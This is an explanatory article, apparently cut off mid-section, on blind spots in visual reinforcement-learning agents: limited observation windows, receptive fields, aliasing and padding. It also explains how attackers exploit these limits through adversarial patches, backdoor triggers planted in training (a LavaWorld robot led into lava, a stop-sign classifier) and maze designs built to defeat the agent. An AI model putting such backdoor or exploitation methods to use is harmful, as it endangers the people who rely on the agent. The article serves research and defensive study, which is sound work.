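# Blind spots in visual agents: limited views, receptive fields and how attackers exploit them

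## What a visual agent can see and what its network can combine

A visual agent is a program or robot that chooses its actions from images or image-like data, such as a car that steers by camera or a program that operates a computer from screenshots. Most such agents have a limited view of their environment, and the neural network that processes the view may combine only nearby parts of it. Either limit can create a blind spot, which is a feature that matters for the right action but that the agent does not detect or does not use correctly. Blind spots cause accidents, and attackers can exploit them.

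### A robot with a 7×7 view

A simulated robot in a task called LavaWorld shows both limits. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) adapted the task from Minigrid, a popular library of grid environments for reinforcement learning (training an agent by rewarding it for what it does). The robot starts in the top-left corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the bottom-right corner. A row or column of lava with a single gap crosses the grid, and the positions of the lava and the gap change at random from one episode to the next. The robot can step forward, turn left or turn right. It earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the reward is larger the sooner it arrives.

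The robot's input is the block of 7×7 cells in front of it. Three numbers describe each cell (type, colour and some state information), so the robot acts on 147 numbers at a time. If the gap in the lava is outside the block, those numbers don't show where it is.

The usual mathematical model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components, which in LavaWorld come out as follows:

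- $S$, the states: the complete layout of the grid together with the robot's position and heading.
- $A$, the actions: forward, left, right.
- $T(s,a,s')$, the transitions: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$, the reward expected for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\Omega$, the observations: every 7×7 block the robot could receive.
- $O(s',a,o)$, the observation function: the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

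The last component determines the robot's observation window, the part of the environment that its sensor delivers at one moment. In Minigrid the observation function is deterministic, and *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) writes it as a function from states to observations (the paper also swaps the letters $\Omega$ and $O$). The function takes the full grid and returns only the block in front of the robot.

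An agent's view can change while its environment stays the same. In the Minigrid documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Action Bonus* page lists three inputs for the same 11×11 lava environment: 7×7 cells by default, 5×5 with a narrower view, and 11×11 with the whole map. The default view covers at most 49 of the 121 cells. The lava, the goal and the rewards are the same in all three. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (2025) reports testing a software agent on 20 Minigrid tasks with the full map and with the partial view, and the full map was easier for the agent.

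Designers also choose where to place the window. In *PRIMAL*, Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018) trained robots to find their way through a crowded grid and gave each one a 10×10 view centred on itself. A robot's goal often lies beyond that view, so they supplied the goal's direction and distance as extra inputs.

Partial observability means that one observation does not determine the state. An agent that maps its latest observation straight to an action must then do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". (Two states that produce the same observation are a case of perceptual aliasing.) Choosing at random among actions helps somewhat, because it keeps the agent from repeating one mistake forever. To act really well the agent needs memory. In the POMDP framework the memory takes the form of a belief state $b$,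 a probability for each state of the world, which the agent updates after every step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old probabilities using the transitions. The factor in front raises the probabilities of states that would explain the new observation and lowers the others, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

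Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts in one of those three, each equally likely, and tries to move east. Each move goes east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and the robot stays put if it hits the end of the corridor. After one attempt that does not reveal the goal, the probabilities that the robot is in the first, second and fourth cells are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such attempt, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot can therefore estimate its position fairly well even though it received the same observation both times.

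Neural network agents seldom compute a belief state explicitly. A recurrent policy, which carries an internal memory from one time step to the next, has to learn a substitute. PRIMAL's robots use a long short-term memory unit, a common recurrent component.

### How far a convolutional network reaches

All of this concerns the data that reach the agent. The network that processes the data also has its own limits, which we can calculate for convolutional networks.

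A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the weights, adds up the products and writes the sum into one cell of an output grid, called the feature map. The stride is the distance the kernel moves at each step. A stride of 2 skips every other position that a stride of 1 would cover, so the feature map is about half as wide.

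One unit in the first feature map therefore depends on a patch of the input no larger than the kernel. A unit in the next map depends on a patch of the first map, and through it on a somewhat larger patch of the input. The region of the input that can affect a unit is the unit's receptive field. If layer $l$ has a kernel $k_l$ cells wide and stride $s_l$, the width of the receptive field grows like this:

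$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

A kernel of width $k_l$ covers $k_l - 1$ neighbours beyond the first cell, and the product gives the spacing of those neighbours in input pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the same total as a single sum over the layers.

Take three layers with 3×3 kernels. With stride 1 throughout, each layer adds two pixels:

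$$1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7$$

Now give the first layer stride 2. Its own contribution does not change, because the product covers only earlier layers, but each later layer adds twice as much:

$$1 + 2 + (2 \times 2) + (2 \times 2) = 11$$

One of the two networks that Ashcraft and colleagues trained for LavaWorld begins with three 2×2 convolutions. If these use stride 1 with no other layers between them, each unit in the last one has a receptive field of 4×4 cells, too small to cover the 7×7 window. Pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their maximum or average, counts in the receptive-field formula like any other layer. A 2×2 pooling step with stride 2 after the first convolution would increase the field to 7×7.

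Networks for classifying photographs have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues computed a receptive field 195 pixels wide for a version of AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for the 50-layer ResNet and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. In the newer networks, the receptive field usually covers the entire input image.

### Influence fades towards the edge

Such a unit does not necessarily use all parts of the image equally. The formula shows that pixels outside the receptive field cannot affect the unit, but it does not give the influence of each pixel inside, which may be tiny.

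Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured that influence by a derivative, the rate at which an output unit changes as one input pixel changes slightly. They call the region where this influence is not negligible the effective receptive field. But Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use the same term for the whole area that can influence a unit, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical receptive field.

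The reason for the fading is easiest to follow in a network whose weights all equal 1 and which does nothing but convolve. The derivative then simply counts the paths from a pixel to the output unit. For three layers with kernels three cells wide, along one dimension, the path counts across the seven pixels of the receptive field are

$$1,\ 3,\ 6,\ 7,\ 6,\ 3,\ 1$$

In two dimensions, the number of paths from a pixel to the output is the row count times the column count, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

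As layers accumulate, this profile approaches the bell shape of a Gaussian curve. For $n$ layers with kernels of width $k$ and equal weights, Luo and colleagues derive its standard deviation:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Going from three 3×3 layers to twelve increases the effective field from about 1.4 pixels to about 2.8, while the theoretical field grows from 7 pixels to 25. In general, the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers and the effective field in proportion to its square root, so a deeper network of this kind uses a smaller fraction of its theoretical field.

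The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, such as statistically similar weights in every layer, but the experimental results were close to the prediction: on a logarithmic plot, the effective field grew with depth at a slope of 0.56, against a predicted 0.5. Training widens the effective field but leaves it well short of the theoretical one. For a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, Luo and colleagues computed a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels and observed an effective field about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. A circle 150 pixels across covers about 7 per cent of the theoretical square. In a classifier for 32×32 images, the theoretical field was 74×74, yet the effective field did not fill the image even after training. Larger strides and more widely spaced kernel weights also widen the effective field, while connections that skip layers narrow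 it.

The derivative is limited as a measure for security because it describes small changes, and Luo and colleagues mostly averaged it over inputs. An attacker can make large changes and choose the input. The attacker might therefore still influence a unit through a pixel outside its effective field, though not through one outside its theoretical field.

### Bringing distant regions together

Most networks combine local features from across the image. A fully connected layer gives every unit a weight for every value in the layer below, so anything in the feature map can affect the output. Global pooling averages each feature over all positions or keeps its highest value. Attention, the central operation in transformer networks, computes for each position a weighted mixture of the other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *PATCHCURE*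 that in vision transformers the features of every layer can have a receptive field as large as the image.

Features computed before a late fully connected layer remain local. Suppose lava fills all but one of the seven columns in a row of the robot's view. A unit that covers four columns can detect a gap among them, but not whether it is the only gap in the row. A later layer has to compute that from the outputs of several units, using only the information those outputs retain. Global average pooling makes this harder because averaging over all positions preserves the overall amount of a feature but loses its location.

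Ashcraft and colleagues also trained a second design whose first layer is fully connected, so every unit in it can use all 147 numbers in the observation. Across about 60 models of each design, both the convolutional and the fully connected agents reached the goal in 98 per cent of episodes. This is only weak evidence that locality makes no difference, because training stopped once a model reached 98 per cent.

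### Four sources of blind spots

A robot that walks into lava may have failed for any of four reasons:

1. The feature lay outside the sensor's window. Sartoretti and colleagues mention a robot that cannot observe that a long hallway is a dead end.
2. The feature lay at the border. A kernel at the edge of an image runs out of neighbours, and the network usually makes up the difference with padding, values added around the image. Part of what a unit there receives is then filler.
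3. The feature was in view, but the network did not combine it with whatever gave it its meaning. The parts may lie too far apart for any one unit, or training may never have taught the later layers to connect them.
4. The agent saw the feature earlier and has forgotten it, because it has no memory or because its memory did not keep the right thing.

A fix for one of these limits may not help with another. PRIMAL's network has six 3×3 convolutions before its last convolutional layer, and those six alone give a receptive field at least 13 cells wide, more than the 10-cell view. A deeper network would not reveal the end of the hallway, because that part of the map is missing from the input. The LavaWorld robot could have the opposite problem if it were given the full 11×11 map. The gap would always be in the input, but units with a 4×4 field would cover a much smaller share of it than before,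 so later layers would have to combine more of the information.

Borders can also arise in the data before a network processes it. When a PRIMAL robot is near the edge of its world, the software fills the cells beyond the edge with obstacles. This is sensible, but it makes the edge look like a wall.

### What an attacker controls

Some attackers need only arrange the environment, without changing the model or the sensor data. They place a wall, a hazard or a game piece so that a crucial feature falls into a blind spot.

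An adversarial patch is a visible, localized pattern that an attacker has optimized to make a model err when the pattern appears in the input. Xiang and colleagues study attacks on models that are already trained and in use. The attacker can choose the location of one restricted region of the image and set its pixels to any values, but cannot alter pixels outside it. The attacker does not need access to the camera, because a printed patch stuck on an object will appear in any photograph of the scene.

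A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or an event. Ashcraft and colleagues describe an early example by Gu and colleagues, in which a street-sign classifier read a stop sign with a square yellow sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The sticker might look like an adversarial patch, but almost any pattern can serve as a backdoor trigger because training gives it its effect, whereas the maker of a patch must search for a pattern that exploits what the model has already learned. The same sticker should have little effect on a model trained without the backdoor.

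This attacker has to control some part of training. Ashcraft and colleagues describe a "strong" threat model, in which the attacker runs the training, and a "weak" one, in which the victim runs the training but the attacker corrupts the environment. Their experiments assume the strong model. The attacker must also present the trigger to the trained agent. An in-distribution trigger can occur naturally in the environment, so the attacker only has to arrange the scene. An out-of-distribution trigger never occurs there, so the attacker has to insert it between the sensor and the network.

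The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacked model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it means little without a measure of normal behaviour, because a robot that always walked into lava would be easy to detect. In LavaWorld, the attackers wanted the robot to walk into lava only when a trigger was present. With the trigger, the backdoored robots entered the lava in 98 per cent of episodes, whether their networks were convolutional or fully connected. Without it, they reached the goal in 99 and 98 per cent of episodes respectively. These averages cover only models that had learned the intended behaviour, and some training runs did not produce one.

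The trigger in that experiment was an out-of-distribution change, a single arithmetic operation applied to every number in the observation. It reached every unit of the network at once, regardless of the size of the window or the receptive field. A trigger that is an object in the world has to enter the window before it can affect the network.

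## What lies outside the observation window

An object outside the observation window can determine how an episode ends without affecting what the agent does. Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a maze, with a pit just out of view. The pit is down the right passage in one maze and down the left passage in another, but the robot receives the same observation in both. This is called perceptual aliasing, and a policy without memory has to treat both mazes alike.

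More training can make such a policy more likely to go left or right, but only by the same amount in both mazes. Even perfect memory helps only if the agent has already seen something that distinguishes the mazes. If they have looked the same all the way to the fork, the agent has to explore to find out which one it is in.

### Two mazes and the price of looking

The left passage is safe in maze A, and the right passage is safe in maze B. The robot gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can look before it chooses, which reveals which maze it is in but reduces its reward by 0.1. In training, 95 per cent of the mazes it meets are A.

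| Policy | Pay in A | Pay in B | Training average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Look first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the average reward, so it favours the policy of going left without looking. Over 1,000 training mazes, that policy fails 50 times but still earns 50 more points than the policy that looks. An attacker who always builds B reduces that policy's reward to zero.

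Randomizing gives the robot some protection. If it goes left with probability $q$, its expected reward is $q$ in maze A and $1-q$ in maze B. An attacker who knows $q$ will build the maze with the lower expected reward, so the robot's best choice is $q = 0.5$, which guarantees 0.5, compared with 0.9 if it looks first.

Let $p$ be the share of A among the training mazes and $c$ the cost of looking. Going left earns $p$ on average and looking earns $1-c$, so looking is the better policy when

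$$p < 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.1$ the threshold is 90 per cent. (Below 10 per cent it would again be better not to look, and to go right every time.) A designer who wants the robot to look can therefore either raise the share of B in training from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent or reduce the penalty for looking to below 0.05.

The attacker needs to control only some of the mazes. If the attacker builds B in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases and the rest follow the training mix, going left earns $0.95(1-\varepsilon)$, which drops below 0.9 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 5.3 per cent.

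A robot that computes its beliefs exactly would make the same choice. The maze stays what it is while the robot moves, so the sum over transitions drops out of the belief update and leaves

$$b'(B) = \frac{O(B,o)\,b(B)}{O(A,o)\,b(A) + O(B,o)\,b(B)}$$

where $O(B,o)$ is the probability of the observation $o$ in maze B. At the fork $O(A,o)$ and $O(B,o)$ are equal, so they cancel and the robot's belief in B stays at the 5 per cent it learned in training. A look that always reveals the maze moves the belief to 0 or 1.

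A less reliable look may change nothing at all. Suppose it gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and it indicates B. The belief in B rises to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.32$$

The robot's belief still favours A, so it still goes left. With this training mix, a look has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time to change the robot's decision, and a look that can't change it is not worth taking. Yet against the attacker, a robot that simply trusted the 90 per cent look would earn 0.8. The robot updates its belief correctly, but it starts from probabilities that describe the training mazes, which the attacker has replaced.

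### Training against a maze builder

One response is adversarial reinforcement learning, which *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) describes. An opponent partly controls the agent during training and tries to lower its reward, so the agent learns to anticipate interference.

An opponent that builds whole mazes only to minimize the agent's reward can wall off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from such a maze. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem with PAIRED, a method introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. PAIRED trains the maze generator to maximize regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned in the same maze. It estimates this gap by training a second agent and comparing the two scores. An impossible maze produces no gap because both agents fail.

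In the two-maze example, the highest possible reward is 1 in either maze. Going left has a regret of 0 in A and 1 in B, so the generator would build B. If the robot switched to always going right, the generator would switch to A. Looking first has a regret of 0.1 in both mazes, which is the lowest worst-case regret of any policy in the table. If it can produce both mazes, a generator like this can therefore make training favour looking first, which the original 95 per cent mix discouraged. It can't train the robot on a hazard that its designers didn't enable it to build.

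*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that already have a blind spot because their representation of the world lacks a feature they need to distinguish states that require different actions. It uses an overseer's demonstrations or corrections to train a second model that predicts where the agent is likely to go wrong. Aliasing makes this feedback inconsistent. An overseer watching the left-going robot would approve of its choice at the fork 19 times out of 20 and correct it once, even though the robot's observation would be the same every time. The method has to decide from such mixed labels whether the observation marks a blind spot. Rare failures, which an attacker would look for, are hard to find this way.

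### Unhandled partial observability in security research

Agents that defend or test computer systems constantly face this problem because their opponents hide. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and checked each for 11 methodological errors, including treating a partially observable task as if the agent could see everything.

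Two reviewers judged each of the 66 papers independently. They found the error clearly in 20 papers and in a lesser form in another 20, a total of 61 per cent. Eight of these 40 papers acknowledged the problem but did nothing about it. The other 26 either handled partial observability or worked on a task that did not have it. The reviewers' initial agreement on this error was 73 per cent, the lowest for any of the 11 errors. They settled ambiguous cases in the paper's favour, so harsh marking probably did not inflate the count, but the distinction between "clear" and "lesser" is fairly imprecise.

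McFadden and colleagues argue that agents with limited views develop blind spots that malicious actors can exploit. Their review does not test that claim, but it includes an experiment on how aliasing harms an agent's performance when nobody is exploiting it. Aliasing means that different situations look the same to the agent. The agent in the experiment, Link, looks for places where a website would let an outsider inject code into its pages. Link's designers described its attempts with 47 numbers, some of which covered several cases. One number stood for any of several HTML tags, so Link could change its attempt and see no change in its input. This aliasing came from how the designers encoded the data, so a larger observation window would not have removed it.

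Splitting the merged entries gave 53 numbers. Over 20 training runs, the share of vulnerabilities that Link found rose from 75.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 91) to 85.3 per cent (77 to 94). The intervals overlap so much that the average gain of ten points could be partly luck, although the split encoding also produced steadier results.

In a second experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained agents to disguise malware reports from a detector, and gave only some of them access to the detector's internal state. The agents with access did not reliably do better than those without it, and an agent that chose its actions at random already did well. Removing aliasing makes a better policy possible but does not guarantee that training will find it.

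### Changing the size of the window

Several groups have varied the window directly. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, did so on four Minigrid tasks, with the full map, the default 7×7 view and a 5×5 view. One of their agents was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard design that learns how much reward to expect from each action. Its average success rates over three training runs, in per cent, were:

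| Task | Full map | 7×7 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FourRooms | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 4.7 | 90.7 | 87.3 |
| Memory | 40.0 | 22.0 | 49.3 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about the effect of window size, because the DQN hardly learned those tasks at any size. In Dynamic Obstacles, where the agent crosses a room among moving obstacles, the full map was by far the worst input. The full map contains more numbers to learn from. It is also usually drawn in a fixed orientation with the agent moving across it, whereas the local views turn with the agent. The inputs may therefore have differed in more than the amount of information.

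The Memory task is similar to the two-maze example. The agent sees an object at the start, walks down a corridor to a fork, and has to turn towards the matching object. At the fork, the first object is outside a small window, so an agent without memory can only guess. Guessing would succeed about half the time, which is close to the DQN's 49.3 per cent with the 5×5 view. The full map shows both ends of the corridor at once, but the DQN succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, with large differences between runs, because the network failed to use information that was in the observation.

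Zhang and colleagues compared the DQN with programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the GPT-6 Astra model. Codex was given the source code of each environment and wrote a program to play the task, using the same observations as the DQN. With the 7×7 view, these programs succeeded every time on all four tasks. When the researchers ran the same programs with another view size, success fell to between 0 and 11 per cent, mostly because the programs expected input in the old format. After Codex revised each program once, without testing it, success returned to 100 per cent in every case except FourRooms with the 5×5 view, where it was 98.7 per cent.

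Seeing 25 cells at a time is enough for these four tasks if the agent keeps a good record of what it has seen. The Memory program stored the object it had seen at the start. The FourRooms program built a map. Codex had read in the source code that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so the program could fill in walls it had never seen. It needed 28.4 actions per episode on average, compared with 34.4 for programs that Codex wrote without access to the source code. An attacker could exploit this shortcut by building a wall with two openings or none, though nobody tested this.

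The StarCraft results separate the loss of information from the format problem, because changing the radius within which each unit can see does not change the format of its input. Zhang and colleagues took programs written for a radius of 9 and ran them with a radius of 5. The win rate fell from 85 per cent to 4 in a battle of eight marines against nine, from 100 to 6 in a battle between mixed groups, and only from 100 to 93 in a battle of three units against five. After one revision by Codex, it was 34 per cent in the mixed-group battle and 2 per cent in the marine battle. Some of the rules depended on seeing units that were now out of range, and rewriting the rules could not bring those units back into view.

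### What a narrower view costs in time

The same paper tested even smaller windows in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks in which the agent follows written instructions such as going to a red ball. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each window size on 2,000 recorded expert runs per task, cropping the recorded observations from 7×7 cells to 5×5 and 3×3.

When the window shrank from 49 cells to 9, success rates changed surprisingly little. Averaged over the six tasks, the decision transformer, the best of the six learned agents, stayed at 65 per cent. The largest drop, from 49 to 42 per cent, was for the agent trained with a method called BEAR. All six agents could use the last 20 steps, so they did not depend on a single view. The losses were concentrated in longer tasks. On GoToSeq, where the agent has to visit several objects in order, BEAR's success rate fell from 57 to 26 per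 cent, while the decision transformer's rose from 70 to 73.

The programs written by Codex solved five of the six tasks every time with the 3×3 view and the sixth 95 per cent of the time, but they took longer:

- Reaching a red ball took 5.4 steps with the 7×7 view and 9.0 with the 3×3 view.
- Placing one object next to another took 12.2 and 18.3 steps.
- GoToSeq took 60 and 136 steps.

These extra steps measure how much looking slows the agent down. An agent with a narrow view can often compensate by turning and exploring, as long as the extra steps do little harm. Where each step reduces the reward, as in LavaWorld, or where a moving hazard gets closer in the meantime, training may again favour the policy that does not look.

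### Cropping the view in unfamiliar levels

Smaller windows can also make an agent better. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained agents on arcade games that normally show the whole level from above. They changed the picture in up to three ways. They moved it so that the player's figure was always in the centre, rotated it so that the figure always faced up, and cropped it to the figure's surroundings. For three of the games they trained on five levels and tested on 45 or 50 new ones. In the fourth, a simplified version of Zelda, the key and the door were always to the left of the player in training and always to the right in the test. The agents won the following percentages of test games:

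| Game | Original view | Centred and rotated | Centred, rotated and cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Zelda | 0.0 | 49.0 | 62.9 |
| Zelda | 0.4 | 0.9 | 22.0 |
| Boulder Dash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Solarfox | 49.0 | 55.1 | 86.4 |

Cropping around the figure also centres it, but Ye and colleagues tested centring alone as well, which isolates the effect of the crop. In all four games, with and without rotation, the cropped version won more of the test games than centring alone. The margins were tiny in Boulder Dash, where every agent played badly.

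On the training levels, the crop lowered the win rate in Zelda from 75 to 66 per cent and in Boulder Dash from 28 to 11, but raised it in Solarfox from 74 to 86 (all with centring and rotation). The Zelda agents with the wider view won almost no games outside the five training levels, so they seem to have memorized those levels.

Cropping doesn't remove every distraction. In Simple Zelda, even agents with a cropped, centred and rotated view kept heading in the direction that had worked in training. Ye and colleagues found that the agents inferred their original direction from the rotated pixels of the player's own figure, which cropping couldn't remove because it was at the centre of the view. The researchers replaced the figure with a plain square, and the win rates in the table come from agents trained with the square.

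Altmann and colleagues tested a change more relevant to safety. Their agent had to cross a 7×9 grid with holes in it. It gained 50 points for reaching the target, lost 1 for each step, and lost 50 for falling into a hole, which ended the episode. They trained the agent on one layout and tested it on another where the holes had moved. One version of the agent saw the whole grid, while another saw only the 5×5 block around itself.

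Both versions learned the training layout, and the one with the small view needed about half as many steps. On the new layout, the agents with the full view scored no better than −50, and a map of their preferred actions shows them walking straight into the nearest hole. The agents with the small view avoided the moved holes and took the shortest route. They could do this from any starting cell, although they had always started in the top-left corner during training.

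The full view included the moved holes. An agent that has seen only one layout can learn where to turn based on its position on the map, without learning how to respond to holes. With the 5×5 view, the agent couldn't rely on its absolute position as easily, so it had to react to the holes themselves.

Results in mazes were more mixed, and no single window size suits every task. Altmann and colleagues trained agents on 100 random 7×7 mazes and tested them on a maze outside that set. The agents with small views scored around 40. The full-view agents did well at first, then got worse as training went on and ended near −100, the score for never reaching the target. When the researchers instead trained agents on one 11×11 maze and tested them on 100 others, all the agents scored low, and the best one saw only the four cells next to it.

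### Separating the frame from the missing information

All of these small views hid part of the scene and kept the agent in the same place within the picture. Either effect could explain why the agents coped better with new levels.

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) separated the two. Their agent moved around a 9×9 room and followed instructions to pick up objects or put them on a bed. In training it learned to pick up all ten objects, but it practised putting only three of them on the bed. The researchers then tested whether it could put the other seven there.

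The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of test trials with a fixed view of the whole room and in 60 per cent with a 5×5 view centred on itself, even though training with the centred view was slower and ended at a slightly lower accuracy. One possible explanation is that seeing only part of the room forced the agent to remember what it saw and so to learn something more general.

Hill and colleagues checked this with a window centred on the agent but twice as large as the room, so that the whole room was always in view. The agent succeeded in 64 per cent of test trials. If hiding part of the room had produced the benefit, the success rate should have dropped back towards 40 per cent. They concluded that the benefit came from the egocentric frame, in which the agent always appears at the same place in the picture and an object one step to its left always looks the same.

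The experiment was small, with five training runs per condition, and results with the 5×5 window varied a lot between runs. The lack of a significant difference between 60 and 64 per cent therefore does not prove that cropping has no effect of its own. The result also seems to conflict with the arcade games, where cropping improved results beyond centring alone. The difference in tasks may explain this. Hill and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar objects and actions in a bare room. Ye and colleagues tested new levels after training on only five, so their agents had detailed scenery to memorize, and cropping removed most of it.

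Altmann and colleagues did not test a centred view of the whole grid with holes, so some of the improvement they attribute to leaving things out of the 5×5 agents' view may come from centring. The centred full view is worth trying first, since it might bring most of the benefit without hiding any hazards.

### When it is safe to confuse two places

A small window makes many different places look alike. Whether this helps or harms the agent depends on whether the right action is the same in all of them. A hole directly to the right requires the same response in every level, so an agent that cannot tell the levels apart can apply what it learned in one to all the others. At the fork between mazes A and B, the right actions differ, so an agent that cannot tell the mazes apart fails.

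This effect on learning can be very large. If every cell is either floor or hole, a 7×9 grid has $2^{63}$ possible layouts, while a 5×5 view has at most $2^{25}$, about 275 billion times fewer. Real levels use only a fraction of these, but an agent with the small view will still see familiar observations far more often.

The cost can be calculated in the simplest case. Suppose two states look the same and occur with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. If one action is right in both, the agent loses nothing by confusing them. If each state needs a different action, worth 1 when right and 0 when wrong, then the best the agent can do without looking is to choose the action for the commoner state, and its average loss is

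$$\min(p,\ 1-p)$$

For the two mazes this is 0.05, a loss small enough that a developer who measures performance on the training mix may reasonably accept it for better generalization. But an attacker chooses $p$ after the agent has settled on its action, and can raise the loss to 1.

Ye and colleagues point out that cropping the agent's view would be harmful in an arcade game where the player should kill an enemy before it grows stronger, because the enemy may be outside the crop while it grows. In Zelda and Solarfox, the crop hides little that matters because most of the important action is near the player. Someone designing a level to defeat the agent would put important things outside the crop.

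A smaller window also gives less warning of moving hazards. A Minigrid robot sits at the middle of the bottom edge of its view, so it sees six cells ahead with a 7×7 view and two with a 3×3 view. If the robot and a hazard each move one cell per step towards each other, the gap closes by two cells per step, and the robot gets three steps of warning with the larger view and one with the smaller. Whatever its size, the view shows nothing behind the robot. The obstacles in Dynamic Obstacles wander at random, which may be why the DQN lost only about three percentage points when its view shrank from 7×7 to 5×5. An obstacle that deliberately approached from behind would be a harder test.

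### Changed conditions and real opponents

None of the experiments on window size included an attacker who exploited the limits of the view. Ye and colleagues used new levels that people or a generator made without regard to the agent's weaknesses. Altmann and colleagues moved the holes once and state that their method does not include adversaries. Hill and colleagues tested new combinations of objects and instructions, and the Minigrid and BabyAI tests changed the view itself. The StarCraft units' opponents were the game's built-in players, which do not adjust their tactics to what the agent can see.

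An experiment in the cybersecurity review comes closer. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to defend a simulated company network of 13 computers. The defender sees only signs of the attacker's activity, and it misses 5 per cent of successful break-ins at the moment they happen. One scripted attacker, B-line, heads straight for the most important server. Another, Meander, tries to take over the whole network on its way there. The defender's score is a sum of penalties, so zero is perfect.

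| Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

A defender trained only against B-line did well against it and very badly against Meander. A defender trained against both scored 25 points higher than the first against Meander, but 21 points lower against B-line. The robot in the two mazes faces a similar tradeoff, since looking first loses it 0.05 per maze on the training mix but prevents a disastrous result in maze B.

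Even here the defender's observations stayed the same, so the experiment shows the effect of an unfamiliar opponent, not of window size. Both attackers also followed fixed scripts instead of searching for moves the defender would miss. To measure how much a small window helps an attacker, researchers would have to train agents with several window sizes, let an opponent search for the worst solvable layout for each, and include a centred view of the whole scene for comparison.

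## Missed objects at the edges of an image

An object inside the observation window can still go undetected if it is close to the edge of the image. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that gave a small but visible traffic light a high score in one frame of a road video and missed it in the next. The car had moved forward between the frames, which shifted the light slightly up or down. The researchers traced the failure to the padding that the network adds around its feature maps.

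### How zeros at the border spread inwards

Without padding, a 3×3 kernel has to stay inside the feature map, so every layer trims one cell from each side. Most networks surround each map with zeros to keep it the same size. According to Alsallakh and colleagues, a network can run up to 50 per cent faster with zero padding than with other kinds.

The zeros change the results near the border. Take a row of cells that all hold the value 1, and a kernel that averages three neighbours. In the interior the average is 1. At the first cell the kernel covers one zero and two ones, so the result is 2/3. The next layer adds a fresh zero and also receives the 2/3:

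| | 1st cell | 2nd cell | 3rd cell | 4th cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1 |

The disturbance moves one cell inwards with every layer. Layers with stride 2 widen the disturbed strip, just as they widen the receptive field. In a trained network some weights are negative, so the zeros may raise a value instead of lowering it.

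A detector turns these features into scores. At each position $x$ it computes a weighted sum for every category, including "background". If $f(x)$ stands for the features that the scene would produce without the disturbance and $\delta(x)$ for the disturbance, the score for category $c$ is roughly

$$w_c \cdot f(x) + w_c \cdot \delta(x)$$

The second term depends mostly on where the object is. If it is positive for "background" and negative for "traffic light", a traffic light at that position needs much stronger features than usual to be detected. (The split is only approximate, because real networks are not linear.)

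### A visible traffic light with a score of 7 per cent

The detector in *Mind the Pad* is publicly available. It detects small objects using 512 feature maps from its 11th convolutional layer and scores possible boxes at 45×80 positions.

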